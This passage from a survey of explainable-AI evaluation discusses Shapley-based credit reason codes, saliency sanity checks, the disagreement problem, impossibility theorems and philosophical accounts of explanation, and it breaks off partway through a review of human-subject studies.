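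How to choose which reasons to give when factors interact remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to her log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), but only in combination. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

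Ranking factors by what each would change alone can also miss factors that matter. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. The legal text does not resolve this problem, because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The law's purposes favour drawing attention to consequential errors, but they don't supply a rule. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two parts of the measure, the good response and the way of combining results, for later work.

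### Testing the methods

Researchers have also tested whether the output of explanation methods depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for heatmaps that mark which pixels mattered to an image classifier. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map after each layer. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

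A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot in both tests. Plain gradients, which record how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled.

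Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. But the signs of the pixel values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, were unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the randomising began. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the bird stays visible whatever the network has learned.

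*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, though some of its observations depended on how the weights were randomised. Researchers still apply the test to new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing it shows little, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a pattern of random speckles would also pass.

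Methods that pass such tests can still contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They minded when the methods named different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

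Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. In the loan example, the Shapley values rank missed payments first, then debt and then income, while removing one feature at a time gives the order debt, income, missed payments. Feature agreement is 0 for the top feature and 1/2 for the top two.

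Their experiments covered six methods, four datasets and eight models, and the methods often disagreed. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a plain gradient and a SHAP value are different quantities, so they needn't match. A conflict is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same perturbations and the same definition of a feature's contribution. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help a data scientist who has two lists and doesn't know which quantity she needs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so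 that explanation methods agree about it more, though methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### Impossibility theorems

There are also mathematical limits on what some attributions can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and their supporters often present these as advantages.

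Now suppose that the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the truth is yes, and specificity is the guaranteed rate when it is no. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 50% on each, and any other way of guessing also gives rates that add up to 100%. The main theorem is that for any test based only on a complete and linear attribution,

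specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing.

A model with income as its only feature shows why. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 0.9 and the average is also 0.9, income gets an attribution of zero, even if a small rise in income would cut her score sharply. If the average is 0.1, income gets 0.8, even if small changes in her income would leave her score unchanged. The attribution depends on how the model scores people whose incomes are far from hers, but she wants to know what would happen if her own income changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result by constructing, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, a model that has both.

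The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to contain these constructions, including ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. It also concerns the worst case, so the models people actually train might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

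People do use the numbers this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the survival comparison. They recommend instead changing the feature in many small ways and running the model each time. For ten features and a sufficiently smooth model, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

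*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail.

The theorems show that Shapley values, which divide up the difference from a baseline, can't answer certain other questions, including the one the applicant is most likely to ask. The theorems don't show that the values themselves are wrong.

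### Do the measures agree in practice?

The loan example was built to produce a conflict, so it can't show how often the measures conflict on real data. Recent experiments suggest that some measures agree fairly well and others hardly at all. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 measures to four models that process scanned documents. Several faithfulness measures showed moderate to strong agreement, but two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not give reliable results. The best explanation method overall was occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and records how the output changes.

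*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proposes a measure that builds a small predictor from the explanation and tests how well that predictor reproduces the model's outputs on new cases. Across all its experiments, the rank correlation between this measure and faithfulness correlation was 0.63. Within a single dataset and model, where someone has to choose between explanation methods, it dropped to 0.45.

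Two versions of the same measure can also give different results. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compared standard measures with versions based on ranks, using 300 explanations of credit decisions. The correlations between the two versions were between 0.72 and 0.80 for faithfulness on three datasets, but as low as 0.56 for complexity.

High agreement would not prove much either. Occlusion explains a prediction by blanking out parts of the input, and many faithfulness measures score explanations the same way, so its good result may partly reflect this similarity. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the objection more generally in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. LIME and SHAP rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, and so do the measures meant to check them. Such a measure may give higher scores to whichever method perturbs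 the input in the same way. They illustrate the need for an independent check with a network that predicts diabetes. For one patient, body-mass index counted against the diagnosis according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to Integrated Gradients.

Their alternative avoids artificial inputs by checking how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's outputs across the real cases in the dataset. But it can give a good score to an explanation that names a feature the model ignores, such as a postcode that correlates with debt. Only experiments with people can show whether a good score on any of these measures predicts a benefit to people.

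### The case for better definitions

Some computational researchers conclude that the field needs more formal work before more user studies. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that most methods began as algorithms, without a definition of the problem they were meant to solve. LIME's inventors, for instance, never specified which features it should highlight, so nobody can say when it is wrong.

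Haufe and colleagues' main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions although it has no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose loan applicants' bank balances are lower just before payday. The day of the month does not predict default by itself, but a good model uses it to correct the balance. In their simplest example, a measured feature X₁ equals Y − X₂, where Y is the outcome and X₂ is noise unrelated to Y. The best model adds X₁ and X₂, which recovers Y exactly, so X₂ gets as much weight as X₁. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to such a feature, although for Shapley values this may depend on how one defines a feature's contribution.

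Erasure tests don't detect the problem, because removing X₂ makes the predictions worse and so an explanation that highlights it looks faithful. Using a model simple enough to read, as Rudin recommends, doesn't help either. A doctor or loan officer who sees the weight on X₂, or sees X₂ highlighted in an explanation, may still wrongly think it is a sign of disease or default.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a formal condition, the statistical association property, which requires any feature a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for most purposes of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or making scientific discoveries. Some newer methods satisfy it under stated conditions. Researchers can test other methods on artificial data where they know the right answer, such as brain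 scans with added synthetic lesions.

But an explanation that names X₂ may still be faithful. If a program changes X₂ while holding X₁ fixed, the output changes, so in that sense the model uses X₂. When X₂ changes in the world, though, X₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. The disagreement is again about which comparisons should count. The property also suits some purposes better than others. A scientist looking for causes of a disease would want to exclude suppressors, while a US lender has to report the factors it scored, which might include the day of the month.

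Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes need different definitions. They propose that developers first use interviews and questionnaires to find out what users, regulators and others need to know, and then turn each need into a formal problem. Developers would next design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers and improve secondary qualities such as robustness. The formal work thus comes after asking people what they want but before testing explanations on them, since Haufe and colleagues consider people's judgements too error-prone to validate a method alone. They concede that nobody can prove formally that a definition captures what a stakeholder meant, and recommend that teams from several disciplines settle the definition by consensus.

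## What do philosophy and psychology require of an explanation?

Philosophers and psychologists have long studied what people want to know when they ask "why?" Miller's survey of their work concentrates on everyday explanation, in which one person tells another why a particular thing happened. He distinguishes this from causal attribution, which means finding the causes. He argues that much XAI research stops at attribution, but the explainer still has to choose which causes to mention and fit that choice to the listener.

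### Why this rather than that?

Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Peter Lipton argues that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

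The small version of the loan case shows how much the answer depends on the foil. The applicant has high debt, a low income and missed payments. She scores 0.9, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.65. Her neighbour also has a low income and missed payments, but he has little debt, so he scores 0.6 and gets a loan. If she asks "why me and not him?", the answer is her debt. The bank lent to her last year, when she had the same debt but a decent income and no missed payments, and scored 0.2. If she asks "why not this time?", the answer is her lower income and missed payments, not her debt. Either change alone would have led to a refusal.

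To answer such questions, a method must take the foil as an input, run the model on both cases, find the features that differ, and check which differences take the score across the limit. Shapley values do part of this, because they compare the applicant with a baseline. But the baseline is often an average over the data, which is probably not the comparison she asked for. Miller notes that most existing work on contrastive questions gives two complete explanations and leaves the user to find the difference.

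People often leave the foil unstated. Lipton showed that reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, because a full answer would still need all the causes of P. The psychologist Denis Hilton suggests using the normal case as the foil. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with typical people who do not have it. In the loan case, somebody would first have to decide which approved applicant counts as normal, and the same choice arises with credit notices.

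Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who ask out of curiosity may want an unbroken causal chain, while those who ask because something surprised them want a contrast. A refused applicant usually wants a contrast, but an auditor may well want the causal chain.

### One or two causes out of many

Hilton drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. The chain contained over 20 events and 30 causes, but people who explain such an accident mention only a few.

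People tend to pick unusual causes when they explain an event. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones who died when a truck hit his car. Some read that he had taken an unusual route home, others that he had left work early. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to undo whichever event was unusual. When they took the viewpoint of the truck driver's family, they more often undid something the driver had done.

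People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues told participants about Mr Bianchi, who came home too late to save his wife. He had stopped at a bar, and three events outside his control had also delayed him. When participants imagined how the outcome could have been different, they overwhelmingly removed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him.

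A method that selected causes in this way would need information on how rare each of the applicant's characteristics is among applicants, and on which of them she can change. It could calculate rarity from the bank's data, but somebody would have to specify that people can pay off debts and cannot lower their age. Selecting causes that people can change is more useful to an applicant, who wants to hear about the debt, than to a regulator looking for discrimination, who needs to hear about the characteristics that nobody can change.

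Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility is easier to compute. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before changing this cause alters the outcome. Removing the applicant's debt is enough to get her the loan, so N is 0 and debt has a responsibility of 1. Removing her missed payments makes a difference only if her income also improves, so N is 1 and their responsibility is 1/2. Income gets 1/2 for the same reason. Debt therefore ranks first, whereas the Shapley values ranked missed payments first. Miller reports that in a team counting game, this measure predicted better than simpler models how players divided responsibility, though judging teammates differs from judging a credit score.

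People also prefer explanations with few causes. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred "she is pregnant" to an explanation with three separate causes. That might be good reasoning, since three separate causes are unlikely to occur together. To test this, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants how common different diseases were, using numbers that made a combination of diseases more likely than a single disease. Their preference for the single disease weakened, but they chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The preference weakened further when she stated the probability of the combination outright.

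This is a problem for anyone explaining a model in which features interact. "You missed payments" is simpler than "your debt and your low income together count for more than either alone", and people may prefer it even when the second sentence is closer to what the model did. LIME already limits the number of features it lists, but a recipient who sees only the shortened list can't tell how much the omitted features mattered.

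People may learn more from longer explanations than from short ones. Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete a music recommender's explanations were, then tested how well participants understood the system. The most accurate and complete explanations produced the best understanding, although they took more effort to use. Leaving causes out did more harm than describing them inaccurately, but inaccurate explanations reduced trust.

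Statistics make poor explanations on their own. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. Telling a loan applicant that "65% of applicants like you default" would be just as unsatisfying. A better explanation would include why such applicants default, but a model trained on correlations may not contain that information.

### Reasons and conversation

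In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. The psychologist Bertram Malle later worked out how people explain behaviour. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a fall, by its causes, and intentional acts mostly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led the person to act. For intentional acts, they may also mention what lay behind those reasons, such as upbringing or character, or what made the act possible.

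If a loan officer had refused the applicant, she could explain that she wanted to avoid a loss and believed the applicant would default. The model's score has causes rather than reasons, but the bank had reasons for deciding to refuse everyone above a certain score. No calculation on the model can recover those reasons, so somebody at the bank has to record why it chose that limit and the model's features.

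Explanation is also a kind of conversation, as Hilton argued, and so follows the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative talk. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. Slugoski and colleagues asked participants to explain why a schoolboy called George had assaulted someone. Participants talked about the circumstances of the fight if they thought the listener already knew about George, and about George if they thought the listener already knew the circumstances.

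Breaking the rule about quantity can measurably weaken the effect of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme, apparently because participants assumed that anything they were told must matter. This didn't happen when the experimenters explained that they had chosen the facts at random. A list of twenty attributions, most of them close to zero, might similarly make the large ones seem less important.

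To follow these rules, a method would need a model of the recipient as well as of the bank's software. In Halpern and Pearl's formal version, the program stores every situation the recipient considers possible and looks for a fact that rules some of them out, so that she can identify the cause. If the applicant doesn't know that the bank counted a card she closed years ago as debt, the program should tell her that fact.

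The program also has to find out whether she has understood. Asking her is unreliable because people tend to think they understand how a familiar device works until they try to explain it step by step, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposes ending an explanation with an examination, in which the listener answers new questions. For example, the bank could ask her what would happen to her score if she paid off half the debt.

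### Must an explanation be true of the model?

Grice's rules forbid saying what one believes to be false, and Hilton treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Miller is less strict, suggesting that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a "less likely explanation that is more convincing" may sometimes be better. The bank's letter citing low income as the reason could meet that standard. Miller acknowledges that the explainer and the recipient have different goals in such cases.

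Philosophers also disagree about this. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts non-pragmatic theories, in which an explanation is the correct answer to a question whether or not anyone can follow it, with pragmatic theories, in which it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. The paper favours pragmatic theories for XAI, but calls for one in which an explanation's quality doesn't depend on each listener's taste.

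Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend the non-pragmatic side. They discuss an 18-layer neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain one of its outputs, they say, one can list every weight and input value and derive the result by arithmetic. This fits the oldest modern account of scientific explanation, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws and facts. They argue that a more complex network is harder to understand but no less explainable, because a longer deduction is still a deduction. They make the same argument for statistical, causal and mechanistic accounts of explanation.

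What users lack, in their view, is interpretation, which means turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. LIME's local approximation is one example. (Broniatowski uses the word "interpretation" differently.)

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) that traditional explanations of opaque models are usually impossible, because they must be true and nobody has the necessary access to the models' inner workings. He proposes that XAI aim for understanding instead. Philosophers have argued that understanding can come partly from falsehoods, as when scientists use simplified models. Páez also points out that a doctor or parole officer will never acquire a computer scientist's expertise, so a theory of explanation that ignores its audience is of little use to them.

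His case for impossibility is the weaker part of his argument. He cites the randomness in how developers select data and train and evaluate networks, but that doesn't prevent anyone from tracing a single output through a finished network whose weights are available. Both he and Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody can take in the result. Unlike him, Erasmus and colleagues think understanding requires an explanation. A simplified account can help only if someone can show how it relates to the explanation it replaces.

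Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplified explanations of AI models against the charge that they merely rationalise what the model did. Scientists knowingly use idealisations, such as frictionless surfaces, and learn from them. Fleisher argues that an explanation can likewise produce adequate understanding without matching the model perfectly or computing its outputs in a similar way.

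The loan example supports him up to a point. Suppose the bank gives the applicant the three single-feature falls (0.1 for missed payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for income) and tells her to add them up. This method gives the wrong score whenever two or more features change. Without missed payments and low income, it predicts a score of 0.6 when the true score is 0.2. Yet for all eight combinations of features, it correctly predicts whether the bank will lend. The list misdescribes how the model scores people, but it would help her decide what to change. It would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the features interact.

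Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has never required strict truth, but distinguishes idealisations from explanations that deceive. The distinction matters because a physicist usually knows where an idealisation breaks down, while an applicant who gets three numbers from a bank doesn't know where that explanation does. Some philosophers of science go further, arguing that the true parts of an idealisation provide the understanding and the false parts only make it convenient.

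*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) takes a different standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that a scientific theory need only fit everything observable. It proposes keeping an auditable record of what people have learned about a model and revising it as observations accumulate. This would improve on explanations that users see once and discard. But Rudin's argument about imitation models applies here too. A theory that the bank judges people by postcode would fit the record until somebody tested applicants whose finances were unusual for their area. And when the bank can inspect the model directly, it has less reason than a physicist to settle for a theory that only fits the observations.

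### Different purposes

How true an explanation must be may depend on who is asking. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sets out which questions an explanation should answer for different stakeholders, and recommends borrowing standards from cognitive science, which also tries to explain how complicated systems behave. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asks what needs explaining, to whom, why and with what instrument. The first three answers determine which instrument is suitable, so no method is best for everyone. For example, a counterfactual may suit an applicant who wants to reapply but not a regulator checking a thousand decisions.

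In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge separates the proximate aim of XAI, explaining some aspect of a model, from the ultimate aims it serves. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) define understanding in terms of what a person can do, which experimenters can test.

These accounts help explain why XAI researchers misunderstand one another, but matching methods to goals doesn't establish which goals are acceptable. If the bank's goal is to have fewer complaints, a soothing falsehood may serve it best. Ruling that out requires a further principle, for example that an explanation must not leave the recipient with false beliefs that matter to her decisions. The three-number list would satisfy this principle for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but the letter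 about income would not.

### Do findings about people apply to models?

The experiments in Miller's survey mostly concern people explaining accidents, illnesses and each other's behaviour. A loan model, by contrast, has no desires and no intention to communicate. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff rejects some philosophers' claim that XAI methods reveal a model's reasons. Even causal language may need care, since Buijsman (2026) interprets XAI in non-causal terms in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*.

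Miller replies that people attribute intentions even to moving triangles, so they will expect explanations of software in terms of intentions too. That is a good reason to anticipate the expectation, but it doesn't make such explanations accurate. His case is strongest for systems that plan, such as a rescue robot whose program contains explicit goals that it can report. The findings about contrast and relevance carry over more easily than those about reasons, because they depend on the person asking rather than on the thing explained.

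A more serious objection is that people's preferences can mislead them. Samland and Waldmann described a department where only administrative assistants may take pens. A professor and an assistant each take one, and no pens are left. Participants rated the professor's action as a cause more than three times as strongly as the assistant's. They seem to have taken "cause" to mean something like "blame". An applicant who reads that missed payments caused her refusal may likewise think she is being blamed, when the attribution only describes the model's arithmetic.

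Explaining can also distort what people learn. Williams and colleagues asked some participants to explain why examples belonged to certain categories and others to think aloud. Those who explained did better on typical cases and worse on exceptions. This would hurt a developer looking for the rare inputs on which a model fails.

One response is to let human preferences choose only among causes that are true of the model. Miller also suggests this when the goal is accuracy, proposing to take the most likely causes and rank them by simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs. This approach would exclude falsehoods, but a selection of true statements can still mislead. The credit notice that listed late payments and recent inquiries was accurate about both, but it gave the applicant no reason to check the credit-use figure.

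### Aligning what the model did with what people read into it

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a stricter condition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They start with text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably received no other input.

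The meaning of those words need not have determined the decision, though a reader will assume it did. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess each system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% by chance. The selector could therefore be passing its own decision to the predictor through the positions of the words it selects. The experiment shows only that the systems' design allows this, not that the predictor used the signal.

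The selector can also hide the real basis for a prediction. In a loan version, it might use an applicant's postcode to determine that she should be refused, then pass on only her missed payments so that the predictor refuses her. The statement "the prediction used only the missed payments" would be true but misleading.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a story about the model's intentions into an explanation, here something like "it summarised the file and then judged the summary". They call an explanation aligned if the model's actual causal process is constrained to behave as that story implies. They propose changing the order of events so that the model first decides from the whole input, then selects part of it as evidence, and then checks that this part alone leads to the same decision. Readers can then take the selection only as evidence for a decision already made, and the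 original model loses no accuracy.

In the small loan example, no single feature passes the check, because none scores above 0.65 alone. Two pairs pass: missed payments with debt (0.7) and debt with low income (0.8). The check gives no way to choose between them, so Jacovi and Goldberg add Lipton's requirement and select evidence that supports the decision over a particular alternative.

This is a better use of psychology than asking people which explanation they like, because it changes the system to fit the reader's assumptions instead of exploiting them. But Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate it with qualitative examples, which can't establish what readers assume. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that alignment is a property of how someone interprets the evidence, since highlighted words have no meaning of their own. Jacovi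 and Goldberg also say that readers' expectations vary with the model, the task and the user. A loan officer might take a highlighted debt figure as evidence for the refusal, while the applicant takes it as a promise that she will get the loan once she pays off the debt.

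## Do explanations that score well help people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a computed score was most appropriate after experiments had shown that it tracks something people need. Several groups have since given people explanations that a program had also scored. The scores were mostly poor predictors of how well people did, although the evidence is more limited than some of the papers' titles suggest.

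### Computed scores and human performance

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people learn how an image classifier behaves. Crowdworkers studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images. They did this three times. One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, drawn by a program that didn't use the classifier. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people, and the three main experiments used 723 who passed the checks, about 30 for each method on each task.

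Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap can reveal the answer without explaining anything, as the highlighted punctuation does in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system.

In the husky task, from the paper that introduced LIME, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the leaf task, it distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. In the fox task, it sorted kit foxes from red foxes and misclassified half of the images participants saw. Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of each heatmap group by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, so a usefulness of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

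| Heatmap | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With GradCAM, participants predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% without a heatmap. On the leaf task, plain gradients raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. No method helped on the fox task. The best method depended on the task, since plain gradients were among the best for leaves and the worst for huskies. Only SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was significantly better than no heatmap on both the husky and leaf tasks.

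Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how far the classifier's score falls. Deletion is closely related to comprehensiveness. Faithfulness was at best weakly related to usefulness, and the relationship may have been negative. Some of the methods that scored best on Deletion were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. The Deletion scores also did not explain why heatmaps failed on the fox task.

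Six methods per task are too few to establish a negative relationship or to rule out a moderate positive one. But they show that a developer who picked a method by its Deletion score could easily have picked a poor one for these participants.

A different calculation predicted usefulness better. Colin and colleagues used a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity to compare the regions that a heatmap highlighted in the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmap helped. If a heatmap highlights the ears of foxes in both classes, people know where to look but not whether the shape, size or colour of the ears matters. This calculation also needs no participants, so it may be possible to predict usefulness without human studies. But the experiment had only three tasks, and the result may mostly reflect differences between them.

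Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 crowdworkers whether faces looked happy or angry. Participants saw only the pixels that an explanation method had ranked highest, starting with 5% of each photograph and increasing to 60%. They recognised the emotion most accurately from the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels, came second, and plain gradients came last. Biessmann and Refiano then ran the network on the same partly hidden photographs, a test much like sufficiency, and found no consistent ranking of the three methods.

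The rest of the paper's title says that the two kinds of measure "Are Not Correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano report no correlation coefficient, and three methods could hardly support one. The human ranking is also suspect. Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, probably helped participants by preserving the outlines of the faces, since they only had to recognise an emotion and answered no questions about the network. The result therefore fits many computational researchers' complaint that people favour explanations that look sensible.

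In the third comparison, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked them to decide whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. The researchers then correlated participants' accuracy with three standard scores for each heatmap. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on a broad set of everyday photographs. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on photographs of dogs and for a second heatmap method on both sets.

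These scores, though, measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility. They don't measure faithfulness, since a heatmap that correctly showed the husky classifier using the snow would score badly. The correlations would probably have been low anyway, because as few as two people judged each image with a given heatmap, which made the accuracy figure for each image very noisy. The researchers also calculated the correlations only for images that the classifier labelled correctly, which leaves out the cases where a user has to catch a mistake.

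At least one computed measure does track human performance. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations needed to run a model on an input. They asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output and to say how it would change if the input changed slightly. Participants' accuracy fell as the count rose. This supports using a count of rules or steps as a proxy for interpretability in models that people can read. It doesn't help with neural networks too large to run by hand.

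None of these experiments tested infidelity or faithfulness correlation, and none compared the faithfulness of explanations for tabular data such as a credit file. They therefore offer no direct evidence on whether a bank's choice between SHAP and LIME, if based on faithfulness scores, would matter to an applicant or a loan officer.

### Ratings and predictions

Measures that involve people can also give conflicting results. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In some tests, the students predicted the model's output for new cases. In others, they saw a case and the model's output, then predicted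 the output for an altered version of the case. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs so that students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

They tried LIME, three other methods and a composite of all four. LIME improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Showing a similar known case, called a prototype, improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points, with a margin of about 8.6. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect. About one in 20 comparisons would look "significant" by chance, so even these two gains are uncertain. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because every student did the test without explanations first. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one kind of explanation.

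One failure relates to the difference between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A method explained a model's positive classification of a film review by the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the model's classification of a version with "teary" in its place. The explanation described what the model does when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help them predict what the model does when the word is missing.

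The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. The composite explanations had the second-highest rating for the income model, yet they improved predictions about it by only 0.3 points. When a student rated an explanation of a review 5 rather than 4, the chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for income was almost the same. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown ratings to be useless, but their data give no reason to rely on them. Ratings were the main measure in many of the human studies that Suh and colleagues counted.

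Predicting a model's output is a more demanding test than rating an explanation, but most users have a different goal. A loan officer, for example, wants to make good loans. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared prediction, which they call a proxy task, with real decisions. Participants looked at photographs of meals. In the proxy task, they predicted whether an AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. In the decision task, they answered that question themselves and could see the AI's recommendation.

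The simulated AI was right 75% of the time and gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

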